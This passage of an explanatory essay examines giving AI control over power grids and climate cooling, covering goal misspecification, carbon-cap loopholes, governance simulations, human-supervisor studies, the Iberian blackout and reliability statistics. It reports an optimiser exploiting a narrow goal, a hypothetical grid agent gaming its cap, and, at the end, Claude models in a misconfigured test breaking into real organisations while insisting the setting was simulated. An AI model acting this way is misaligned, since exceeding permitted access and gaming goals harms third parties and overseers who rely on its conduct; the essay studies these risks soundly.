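| 20° south | 2.60 | 3.30 |
| 45° south | 1.63 | 3.75 |

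Under the average goal, 34% of the cooling went to the equator, after adjusting for the area of ocean in each band, compared with about 21% under the pattern goal. The equatorial band lies under the tropical rain belt, where warm, moist air rises, and the strong cooling suppressed the rain. Uncontrolled warming had made the equator too wet, and the average goal left it too dry by a similar amount. The error in equatorial rainfall was almost ten times smaller under the pattern goal, though rainfall wasn't part of the score. The pattern goal needed about 10% more cooling.

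Anyone who judged the plans only by average land temperature would have picked the one that dried out the equator. The program found a good solution to the problem Dubey and colleagues had given it. It worked correctly and was far too simple to have motives.

They then ran the cooling plan from the pattern goal, unchanged, in two other models. NeuralGCM combines physical equations with learned parts, and LUCIE is entirely learned. The table shows the factor by which each plan reduced the mean-square error over land, compared with leaving the warming alone. A value of 1 means no improvement.

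| Model | Temperature, learned plan | Temperature, 4 K in every band | Rainfall, learned plan | Rainfall, 4 K in every band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAX-GCM | 25.3 | 16.9 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| NeuralGCM | 21.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| LUCIE | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The learned plan did better on every measure in the table, but worse on average land temperature, which the table doesn't include. In JAX-GCM, cooling every band by 4 K brought that average to within 0.05 K of the target, while the learned plan left it 0.25 K too warm.

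Dubey and colleagues also had the program work out new plans inside NeuralGCM and LUCIE. Given the average goal, it concentrated the cooling at the equator in both, as it had in JAX-GCM, so this result doesn't seem to be specific to one model. The pattern goal gave less consistent results, because in LUCIE the program put the most cooling in the subtropics. LUCIE is a weak test here, since its land warmed by only 1.8 K, about half as much as in the other two models. The replays lasted just one year because NeuralGCM becomes unstable after that.

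The experiment is far from a real cooling programme. It sets ocean temperatures directly, which nobody can do in practice, and leaves out how the sea would respond, how particles behave in the air and what it would take to deliver the cooling. Dubey and colleagues describe it as a demonstration of an algorithm. A better goal also helped only when the program had enough bands to work with. With three bands instead of five, the pattern goal still removed about three-quarters of the average land warming, but the overall error in rainfall over land didn't improve.

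The experiment supports Russell by showing a mild version of the problem in a system that people can inspect. It also supports a more modest remedy than his. Dubey and colleagues found the dry equator by checking quantities that the score left out, and fixed it by changing one constant from 0 to 0.5. They recommend making such checks for any plan of this kind. This works if someone thinks of the right thing to check and can check it before anyone acts. They were also lucky that rainfall is closely tied to the pattern of temperature. The aerosol controller that Kravitz and colleagues tested met its temperature targets, but global rainfall still fell. Dubey and colleagues cite other aerosol simulations in which rainfall recovered only when researchers made it a target.

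### Loopholes in a carbon cap

The grid agent's carbon cap is a stand-in for what people want, as the average land temperature was in the ocean experiment. The law limits the tonnes of carbon dioxide that the country's own power stations emit. Presumably it exists to slow climate change without making people cold or poor, but neither aim appears in the inequality the agent has to satisfy.

In the December when the agent is short of carbon budget, it might import a million megawatt-hours from a neighbour that burns coal. Coal plants emit roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, compared with 0.4 tonnes for the gas plants at home. The agent would look more successful because the emissions that count towards the cap would fall by 400,000 tonnes, but actual emissions would rise by 600,000 tonnes, making the climate slightly worse.

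The agent could also comply with the cap by supplying less electricity. If its score penalises every megawatt-hour that customers go without equally, it has no reason to cut power to an aluminium smelter before the home of someone on a ventilator. Offices and hospitals might respond to the cuts by starting their own diesel generators, which emit more per megawatt-hour than a large gas plant, and the cap wouldn't cover those emissions either.

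Engineers can close these gaps one at a time, but the agent may find others. If imports count at the seller's rate of emissions, the neighbour can sell its hydroelectric power across the border and burn more coal for its own customers. Extending the cap to the neighbour would require the neighbour's consent. At some point it becomes easiest to tell the agent what the cap is for and have it ask when a plan satisfies the wording but seems to defeat the purpose. It would have to ask well before December, while the minister still had choices.

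The minister might not give the answer the law's supporters expect. A government about to miss its own target may be happy to meet it on paper with imported coal. An agent that faithfully learned the minister's preferences would then use the loophole on purpose, so it matters whose preferences the agent learns.

### Who may set the goal

A country at least has institutions that can settle the question for its grid. Parliament can pass the cap, a regulator can rule on imports and voters can remove the government. No comparable body exists for the planet's temperature. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) reports that countries have put two resolutions on reflecting sunlight before the UN Environment Assembly, which adopted neither.

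Even ordinary climate diplomacy is struggling. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) notes that the UN conference in Antalya ended in November 2026 without agreeing its main decision. It also reports that researchers read international law as pointing away from solar geoengineering altogether. If governments accepted that reading, there would be no aerosol controller, and nobody would need to choose a target for it.

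The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports that a lone billionaire or rogue state is unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. That would leave the decision mainly to governments with money and aircraft, whose interests differ. Lazard notes that people often define success as limiting the rise in global average temperature, although the cooling would be uneven and climate models disagree about whether some regions would get more rain or less. An average is attractive partly because it lets people set a goal without naming the regions that would do badly.

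ARIA, the British agency behind the gatekeeper plan, also funds research on how such decisions might go. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three two-day crisis simulations that Danielle Young of the University of Leeds ran as part of a project led by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. In total, 35 academics, policy experts, campaigners and practitioners played governments and other parties, each with its own aims and limits. The players could not agree on a framework for governing stratospheric aerosols in any of the simulations.

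Rivalry and concerns about sovereignty drove the talks more than the climate did. Some players used the blurred line between research and deployment to protect their own countries' experiments. Others had no means of producing or checking evidence, so they couldn't take part on equal terms. The people playing scientists were often ignored, especially early on.

The same project produced four scenarios set in 2036. In one, a country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can verify the accusation. More than 250 people contributed to the scenarios, and 22 experts carried out a separate assessment. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) concludes that politics may drive these decisions more than climate science. It also recommends independent monitoring of who is doing what in the atmosphere, which would help countries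 on every side of the argument.

These studies use role-play and structured imagination, and the simulations were designed to find where governance breaks down, so they don't show how likely a real failure is. But they make it hard to assume that anyone will give an AI an agreed goal for the climate. The AI is more likely to start with one government's goal, or with a vague compromise that each country interprets differently.

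Some researchers hope to combine people's preferences mathematically. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman, Russell and colleagues (2024) argue for using social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. ARIA (2024) offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for work on the social, legal and political side of its gatekeeper programme. One project that ARIA lists, led by Markus Brill, aims to find out which risks and safety conditions the people affected would accept, and to combine their answers into requirements that a gatekeeper could enforce.

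Social choice theory is useful here partly because it shows what can go wrong. Imagine three equally large groups of countries with these preferences:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cool the planet back to 1.5°C of warming | Hold today's temperature | No aerosols |
| B | Hold today's temperature | No aerosols | Cool the planet back to 1.5°C of warming |
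| C | No aerosols | Cool the planet back to 1.5°C of warming | Hold today's temperature |

Group C would prefer no aerosols, but if aircraft are going to release particles anyway, it wants them to release enough to save its coral reefs. Two of the three groups prefer cooling to holding, two prefer holding to no aerosols, and two prefer no aerosols to cooling. Whatever the controller does, a majority would rather it did something else. An instruction to do what most countries want would therefore give it no stable target.

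The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options satisfies all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Countries can still choose a method, but they have to decide which condition to give up. They also have to agree on who gets a vote and whether a country's weight depends on its population. The simulated negotiations were likely to stall on questions like these, and an algorithm can't settle them unless the countries have already agreed to accept its answer.

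### Whether capable models already understand the goal

One objection to Russell's example is that it describes a machine with no common sense. Today's language models seldom take instructions so literally. A current model asked for a plan to lower carbon dioxide levels will treat human survival as a requirement. It can also look for flaws in a goal before anyone uses it. An engineer could give it the wording of the carbon cap and ask for ways to comply without reducing emissions, and the answers would very likely include imported coal. These abilities make specifications easier to write than they were in 2019.

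Russell's supporters can reply that understanding a goal isn't the same as pursuing it. A tax adviser may use an understanding of a law's purpose to get round it. Russell told CNN (2023) that nobody knew whether language models had learned goals of their own, or what those goals might be. He thought it natural for them to acquire goals like people's, because they learn by imitating text written by people with goals. Those could include gaining approval and influence as well as keeping the climate stable. A model's fluent account of what ministers want is good evidence that it understands them, but finding out how it will use that understanding requires a different kind of test.

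Developers already tune models on people's ratings, which partly implements Russell's remedy. But he also wants the machine to keep learning what people want while it works, and to act cautiously until it has learned this. A trained model can still take new instructions, but nothing guarantees that it will recognise when it should ask for them.

The objection also applies only to the part of a system that understands language. A practical grid agent would probably work like GridMind, in which a language model hands the calculations to conventional software. The optimiser would have no information about ministers or ventilators. If the language model left imported emissions out of the formula, the optimiser would exploit the omission as readily as Dubey and colleagues' program cooled the equator. There is good reason to have the language model check the result, because a capable one might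 spot the problem.

Understanding people better helps an AI least when they haven't decided what they want. A model that had read every speech and memo about a carbon cap might find that the government had never decided whether imported coal should count, because deciding would have split the cabinet. The model could point this out and list the consequences of each answer. If it picked an answer itself, it would be making policy, however well it understood everyone involved.

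## The view that people must keep the decision

Some people would refuse to hand over control even to an AI with a long record, a sound proof behind it and a good understanding of its goal. They want the decision about which districts lose power on a freezing night to rest with a person whom residents can question, sue or vote out of office. This is a claim about who may hold authority, so test scores can't refute it. Many of them also believe that a human supervisor makes an AI safer, which is a factual claim, and the evidence for it is mixed.

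### Answering for a decision

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argued that people can rely on an AI but can't trust it. Ryan was responding to expert advisers to the European Commission, who wanted people to build a relationship of trust with AI. Philosophers have explained trust in several ways. On the rational account, trusting somebody just means predicting, from the evidence, that they will do what you need. An AI can meet that standard, but Ryan calls this reliance, not trust. The affective account also requires the trusted party to have the right kind of feelings, and the normative account requires them to be someone others can hold responsible. Ryan thinks an AI meets neither requirement.

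Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, defend the opposite view. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, they hold that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, with or without good will. An AI gets its obligations from its functions, which come either from its designers' intentions or from a history of doing something successfully. A dispatch agent that engineers built to keep power lines within their ratings would be trustworthy in that respect if it were strongly disposed to do so.

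Their account explains how an AI can be called trustworthy, but it leaves people without an official to complain to. If the AI cut off power to the wrong district, its makers could retrain or delete it, but neither would help the people who had lost their heating.

Pope Leo XIV has made responsibility central to his teaching on AI. His encyclical of May 2026, as quoted in BizNewsAsia's *Magnifica Humanitas Encyclical on Human Intelligence* (2026), says that AI systems do not have a moral conscience or "bear responsibility for consequences". In October 2026, according to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists that giving such systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, which would arguably include choosing who goes without heating in a freeze.

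The grid company or the minister could take responsibility for the agent, but in 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn make this difficult. If nobody could have predicted what a machine would do, it seems unfair to blame its makers or users, so nobody may be to blame for the harm. The law can partly remedy this by making an owner pay without proof of fault, as many countries do with nuclear plants. This compensates victims and gives companies a reason to take care, but it doesn't give victims an explanation of why somebody chose their district over another.

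Appointing a human supervisor can make things worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system that she barely controlled. A dispatcher who approved 288 schedules a day, with a few seconds for each, could easily become one. It is fair to hold her responsible for a decision only if she had the time and information to decide differently. The moral case therefore depends partly on how well supervision works.

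### Official guidance on industrial control

Government agencies want people in charge mainly for safety. In December 2025 the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance on AI in operational technology (OT). OT is the computers and equipment that run physical systems such as power stations and waterworks. The FBI, the US National Security Agency and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain co-wrote the guidance.

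The strongest warning concerns large language models. The agencies write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments" because they can invent plausible but false information. Safety here means preventing physical harm. The word "almost" leaves a little room for exceptions, and the warning covers only safety decisions. A schedule that only makes electricity cheaper might not count as a safety decision on a mild day, but almost any schedule would when the grid is short of power.

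For AI more generally, the agencies advise owners to limit its active control of equipment "without a human in the loop". They warn that when an AI acts directly, problems can escalate before operators know about them. They also advise owners to decide in advance how badly an AI may perform before the plant goes back to ordinary automation. For AI agents, they recommend error-checking to keep outputs within expected bounds. They expect language models to be used mostly in business offices, on data exported from the plant, and simpler machine learning to be used closer to the machinery.

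The agencies' preferred network design would restrict an AI more than any of this advice would. The plant sends data to the AI, but the AI has no permanent connection back into the plant. Their example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and can only read the plant's data. An AI connected this way could advise the staff but couldn't change a generator's output, however capable it was.

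The guidance is voluntary. It lists better safety and reliability among the benefits of human involvement, but cites no experiments to support this. It also notes that supervision can fail, because staff may rely too much on the AI and lose the skill to run the plant without it.

### European law on AI in infrastructure

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty, but the duty hasn't taken effect yet for infrastructure. Its AI Act treats an AI as high-risk if the supplier intends it as a "safety component" in running the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote the Act's definition of that term in July 2026. A safety component is now a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that only improves performance or automates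 non-safety work doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The grid agent with a carbon cap is hard to classify. Its job is optimisation, but a bad schedule could black out a country, so it would probably count as a safety component under the amended text. The Commission's draft guidelines are narrower. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, they cover an AI only if it protects the infrastructure directly and a government has designated its user as a critical entity. A supplier could argue that its agent only sets schedules and that separate protective devices keep the grid safe.

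The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* makes fine distinctions about which AI systems are high-risk. An AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it does so to support decisions about stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. An AI that forecasts imbalances for the next 15 minutes is not high-risk either, even though the Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect the stability of the grid.

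The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the oversight rule for high-risk systems. Supervisors must be able to interpret the AI's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system with a button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that they should understand what the system can and can't do. None of these rules requires a person to approve each action, so an AI agent could run the grid by itself while a person supervised it.

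The duties will apply to AI in infrastructure from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than lawmakers first planned. Systems in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that replaced its agent's model every few months might struggle to argue that the design hadn't changed. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had finished only the quality management standard for high-risk systems.

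### Refusing any planetary thermostat

Some campaigners want no one, human or AI, to control the planet's temperature. More than 60 climate scientists and governance scholars launched the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement in January 2022, and more than 640 scholars now support it. They believe that deployment "cannot be fairly governed globally". *We Call for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*, the campaign's open letter, asks governments to prevent the technology from becoming a normal part of climate policy. It seeks several commitments from them, including to end public funding for developing the technology, ban outdoor experiments and never deploy it.

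Better AI would do little to address these campaigners' objections. Somebody would still have to choose the targets, even if a controller kept every region exactly on them, and the campaigners think no existing institution has the standing to do so. A reliable controller might worry them more, because it would make deployment look manageable.

Their premise gets some support from the crisis simulations in which the players never agreed on a framework for governing aerosols. But a ban needs international agreement too, and the countries most tempted to cool the planet would have the least reason to sign. If one of them started anyway after decades without field research, it would know less about what it was doing. The campaigners can reply that research makes deployment more likely. Neither side has much evidence about which danger is greater.

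### Whether a supervisor makes control safer

People who want a human in the loop for safety assume the human will notice when the machine is wrong. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with students on a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students with the aid responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

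Professionals are also susceptible. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced graded 82% and 46% correctly.

The missed events in the flight task show a weakness in the European examples. The Commission doesn't treat a tool that warns a control room about coming outages as high-risk, partly because a false warning can't cause an outage. But operators who get used to the warnings may stop looking for trouble when no warning arrives. Telling them to stay aware of automation bias might not help much, since a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it.

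Supervision gets harder as errors become rarer. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools, but when only 1% did, they missed 30%. If a grid agent proposed a schedule every five minutes and one in a thousand was bad, a dispatcher would see a bad one about every three and a half days.

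People can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, those who couldn't scored 74%, and GPT-4 scored about 90% by itself.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. They tended to do better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The losses occurred mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, as dispatchers' work does.

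A simple calculation shows how a supervisor can help with a mediocre agent and do harm with a better one. Let q be the share of the agent's schedules that are bad, d the share of bad schedules that the supervisor catches, f the share of good schedules that she wrongly rejects, and h the chance that a wrong rejection leads to a mistake as serious as a bad schedule. Supervision reduces the number of mistakes only if

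q × d > (1 − q) × f × h.

Suppose the supervisor catches 60% of bad schedules and replaces them with good ones. She also rejects one good schedule in a thousand, and a tenth of those rejections do harm.

| | Agent wrong once in 1,000 | Agent wrong once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad schedules a year without a supervisor | 105 | 10.5 |
| Bad schedules she misses | 42 | 4.2 |
| Mistakes she adds | 10.5 | 10.5 |
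| Total with a supervisor | 52.5 | 14.7 |

The same person halves the weaker agent's mistakes but increases the stronger agent's by 40%. Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined used AI that is now several years old. As models improve, requiring a person's approval will probably make the average result worse on more tasks.

Averages may not be the right measure for a power grid, though. The table gives every mistake equal weight, but one cascading blackout does more damage than a hundred schedules that waste a little gas. A supervisor who missed most small errors would still be worth having if she caught the one that would have blacked out the country. Few of the experiments tested anything like this, because rare disasters are hard to reproduce in a short laboratory session. But the experiments on missed warnings suggest that she would be least alert after a long run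 of good schedules.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Any case for human control must also consider how people and conventional machines perform now. On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in Europe's most severe blackout for more than 20 years. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate and published their conclusions in its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

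The cause was excessive voltage. Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current along a line, and lightly loaded lines tend to push it up. Operators hold it down with equipment that absorbs reactive power, the part of the power flow that builds electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work. When voltage rises too far, generators disconnect to prevent damage. Many generators also absorb reactive power, so losing them can raise the voltage further and make others disconnect.

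| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnects around Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The peninsula falls out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The whole sequence took 24 seconds. Spain's control room could lower the voltage with equipment called shunt reactors, but staff switched them on and off by hand. They had disconnected some of the reactors earlier, when oscillations on the grid made the voltage drop. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and staff couldn't connect the rest by hand in time.

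The automatic systems did badly too. Emergency software cut off customers, the standard response to a power shortage, but this couldn't stop a collapse that had started with too much voltage. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage. Many of the settings for when generators should disconnect differed from the official requirements or didn't suit the grid. Many wind and solar plants ran in a mode that didn't adjust for voltage.

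None of this equipment was AI, and the blackout is only weak evidence that an AI would have prevented it. ENTSO-E calls it the first of its kind, so a model trained on earlier European blackouts would have had no example to learn from. ENTSO-E (2026) says the recommended remedies use existing technology. An ordinary controller that connected the reactors whenever voltage passed a threshold might have helped as much as a highly capable model. The case for automating fast, narrow jobs is therefore stronger than the case for giving an agent control of the whole grid.

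The blackout also complicates the argument from accountability. People had made or approved every rule and setting involved, yet it was hard to say who should answer for the result. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, reported that its reactors had worked correctly and that certain generators had failed to control voltage as the regulations required. According to pv magazine, the later inquiry spread responsibility among Red Eléctrica, the generators and the regulatory framework. It also found that the operators couldn't see in real time how far the generators were falling short. ENTSO-E's panel left the question of liability to the national authorities.

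Defenders of human control can fairly say that these authorities at least have people and companies to pursue. Investigators could compare what each party did with what the rules required, and recommend better rules. They could do much the same with an AI agent if it kept good logs, but the explanation it gave for a decision might not be the real reason for it.

### Authority over limits and goals

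People can keep authority without approving every action. Parliaments do this when they set a central bank's inflation target and leave the monthly interest rate to the bank. For a power grid, a minister could decide in summer whether imported coal power is acceptable, how much of the carbon budget to save for December, and which customers should lose power last. The agent would choose the five-minute schedules within those limits and have to ask before exceeding them.

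How much a person can usefully decide depends on the time available.

| Decision | Time available | What people can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting a reactor as voltage climbs | Seconds | The threshold, in advance |
| Setting the next five-minute schedule | Minutes | The limits in advance, with checks on a sample afterwards |
| Cutting off districts in a shortage | Minutes to hours | The order of priority in advance, and the cut itself if time allows |
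| Using the carbon budget faster than planned | Weeks | The decision itself |
| Changing an aerosol dose | Months | The decision itself |

On this reasoning, the case for human approval is weakest for the fastest jobs on a grid and strongest for cooling the planet, where a committee could vote on every change of dose. An AI could still estimate the right dose. The committee might accept that estimate too readily, but other scientists could check it first.

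This arrangement also has weaknesses. People can set the limits badly, as they did in Spain, where the maximum permitted voltage of 435 kilovolts (compared with 420 in Portugal) left little room before generators began to disconnect. An agent can also stay within its limits all year and still leave the minister with no good options, as in the December cold spell example. The limits would have to protect her choices as well as the equipment, for example by requiring the agent to warn her as soon as the chance of a December shortfall passed 5%.

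Experiments could settle at least part of the dispute over safety. Researchers could put professional dispatchers in a realistic simulator and compare four arrangements: the dispatcher alone, the agent alone, an agent whose every schedule needs approval, and an agent that acts within limits and asks about exceptions. They would plant faults in the agent's schedules and count how many the dispatchers caught, how many good schedules they rejected and how much damage followed. If a team caught 45 of 60 planted faults, its detection rate would be 75%, give or take 11 percentage points. The trial would have to run for months, because an hour-long test would reveal little about how vigilant dispatchers are after a quiet winter.

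Control rooms could continue the test after deployment. Airport security services already project false images of weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them. This also makes targets less rare, which may keep staff alert. A grid company could do the same with bad schedules, as long as a separate system stopped them from taking effect. But somebody would have to think of each planted fault, so a good detection rate wouldn't guarantee that dispatchers would catch an unfamiliar one.

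If such trials showed that human operators caught few serious faults by approving each schedule, people who want a human in the loop only for safety would have little reason to insist on it. People who care about accountability could accept that result and still object to an agent that decided for itself which districts to black out. They would want to know who had chosen the order of the cuts, and whether that person would have to defend it in public.

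## Whether testing can rule out rare disasters

People who trust a good record and people who demand proof disagree partly about how to calculate the length of record needed to rule out a disaster of a given rarity. Ten years without a national blackout is a good record for a grid agent, but it doesn't show whether the agent would cause one every 50 years or every 10,000. Anyone who wants to hand over control because of a good record needs to know how long that record must be.

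### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of causing a disaster every year, and one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. Its chance of getting through n years without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians usually dismiss any value of p that would have made the record less than 5% likely, so the largest value left satisfies

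(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 years without a disaster, an observer can be 95% confident that the chance of one is below 1% a year. Showing with the same confidence that disasters happen less than once in 10,000 years takes 30,000 clean years, or about 47,000 years if one disaster occurs during the test. Ten clean years can't rule out a 25% chance of disaster each year at that confidence level. An agent that causes a disaster every 50 years on average has an 82% chance of a clean first decade.

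Counting decisions instead of years doesn't lower the limit on how often disasters could happen. If an agent makes 105,120 decisions in a year without a disaster, its failure rate is probably below 3 in 105,120. But it will make another 105,120 decisions next year, so the limit is still three disasters a year.

Defenders of the record can answer that nobody holds human dispatchers to a standard of one disaster in 10,000 years. If dispatchers cause a national blackout about once every 30 years, 90 years without one under the agent would be enough to show that it does better. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes a similar point about surgical robots, since surgeons fail often enough that a moderately reliable robot could lower the risk. The stricter standard makes more sense for harms that human operators have rarely or never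 caused, such as a national blackout lasting weeks.

### Many copies and many versions

Engineers can shorten the wait for a rare failure by testing many copies at once, but the wait can still be too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and the equipment was usually too expensive to test more than ten.

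Copies of an agent also provide separate evidence only if they face different conditions. If thirty national grids on one continent ran the same agent for ten years without a disaster, the 300 grid-years would suggest that the chance of a disaster is below 1% a year, provided those years were independent. But suppose the agent has a fault that appears only in a continent-wide freeze, which happens about once in 50 years. The grids share the same ten years of weather, so there is an 82% chance that no such freeze has occurred. The true rate of disaster is 2% a year, twice the supposed limit, and the disaster would hit all 30 grids in the same week.

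A company might instead run three differently written programs and follow the majority. Butler and Finelli worked through a case in which each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. The chance of two programs failing together in any given hour would be about one in 90 million if their failures were independent, but it could be as high as one in 100 if the programs tended to fail on the same inputs.

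John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately still tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Language models also share errors, so a vote among three of them would have the same weakness.

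Testing can't easily reveal how often good programs fail together, either. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, joint failures happen roughly a thousand times more often than they would if the programs failed independently, yet a team could test for 100 years and probably never see one.

### Updates and earlier evidence

Even a small repair makes an agent's past record weaker evidence of its reliability, because the repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nothing limits how bad that fault might be. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes' downtime a year until 15 January 1990, when a flaw in a recent software update disrupted AT&T's long-distance network for about nine hours.

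Counting safe updates is as impractical as counting safe years. If a company updates its agent twice a year and wants less than one disaster in 10,000 years, fewer than one update in 20,000 can introduce a fault that causes a disaster before the next update. Showing this by counting would take 60,000 updates without such a fault. An update to a trained model may also change its behaviour far more widely than a repair to a few lines of code would.

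Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a record says about the future. For someone who starts with no other information, the chance that a system with t₀ clean years behind it will last another t years is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After ten years without a disaster, the odds of another ten without one are even, but we can be 95% confident of only about six more months. The company may have replaced the model by then.

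Evidence from before the test can help, and in the simplest version of their calculation it works like extra clean years. If engineers have reasons worth b years, the chance becomes

(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t).

For a ten-year trial to give even odds of 10,000 clean years, b has to be 9,990. Nearly all the confidence would then come from the earlier evidence rather than the trial.

Few kinds of earlier evidence are that strong. If a developer has built ten agents that all proved safe enough, the same style of reasoning gives an 11/12 chance that the next one will too, leaving about an 8% chance that it won't. Even that assumes the new agent resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good measure of how similar two programs are. A simple design helps, as does a proof, though a proof is only as reliable as the world model it assumes. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining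 all these sources would raise confidence somewhat but still leave it far short of the highest targets.

Industry has mostly accepted the gap between the reliability that critical systems need and what testing can demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems, but recognises that it can hardly ever demonstrate extreme reliability. Aviation regulators approved flight software because it was carefully developed, without requiring a measured failure rate. Airliners have been very safe since, which supports the case for trusting track records. But most of that evidence came from millions of separate flights after the aircraft entered service, and each crash destroyed only one aircraft.

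### One planet and slow results

A cooling programme could never build up a record like that, because there is only one Earth to test it on, there is no untreated Earth for comparison, and each result takes years to appear.

*Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (Petchetti and Visioni, 2026) compares five ways of cooling the planet by releasing particles into the stratosphere. In the simulations, cooling began in 2035 and reduced global warming from about 1.5°C to 1.0°C over ten years. The strategies released particles at the equator, at 15°, 30° or 60° north and south, or at several latitudes in changing amounts. All five used feedback to hold the same global temperature.

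Sai Charan Petchetti and Daniele Visioni trained a simple statistical program on two runs of each strategy, then tested whether it could identify the strategy used in a third run from a single year's average temperatures, rainfall and polar sea ice. It became reliable only 8 to 14 years after the cooling began, depending on which averages it used. Its accuracy in the best year was 87%, compared with 20% for guessing. Global temperature barely helped, because every strategy had kept it at the same level.

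Other questions take less time to answer. Earlier work that Petchetti and Visioni discuss found that, after about five years, land temperatures could show whether anyone was cooling the planet. Another study distinguished seven uncontrolled injection sites within about two years.

The figure of 8 to 14 years comes from a single climate model with three runs per strategy, and more runs might have shortened it. Changing one setting in the program also moved the date by up to six years. Operators would already know where they had released the particles, but they would still need to know what the particles were doing to each region. The study suggests that the weather could hide the differences between reasonable plans for about a decade.

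If each decade counts as one trial, a century of cooling without a regional disaster would still be consistent with about a 26% chance of one in the next decade. Even this estimate is optimistic, because greenhouse gas levels would keep changing, so later decades would differ from earlier ones. Running a plan in other climate models adds some evidence, but the models may share errors.

### Whether an AI behaves in the field as it does in tests

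Everything so far assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Unlike a thermostat, a capable model can sometimes distinguish between the two, though it may also mistake one for the other.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which testing went wrong. Testers told Claude models that they were in a simulated security exercise with no internet access. A configuration mistake gave the models internet access, and they broke into real organisations' systems while trying to complete the exercise. The usual safeguards against such behaviour were off, as is normal in these tests.

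The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated despite clear evidence that they weren't. Researchers restarted the episode from several points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped as soon as it worked out that its target was real, but it kept going in most re-runs from an earlier point.

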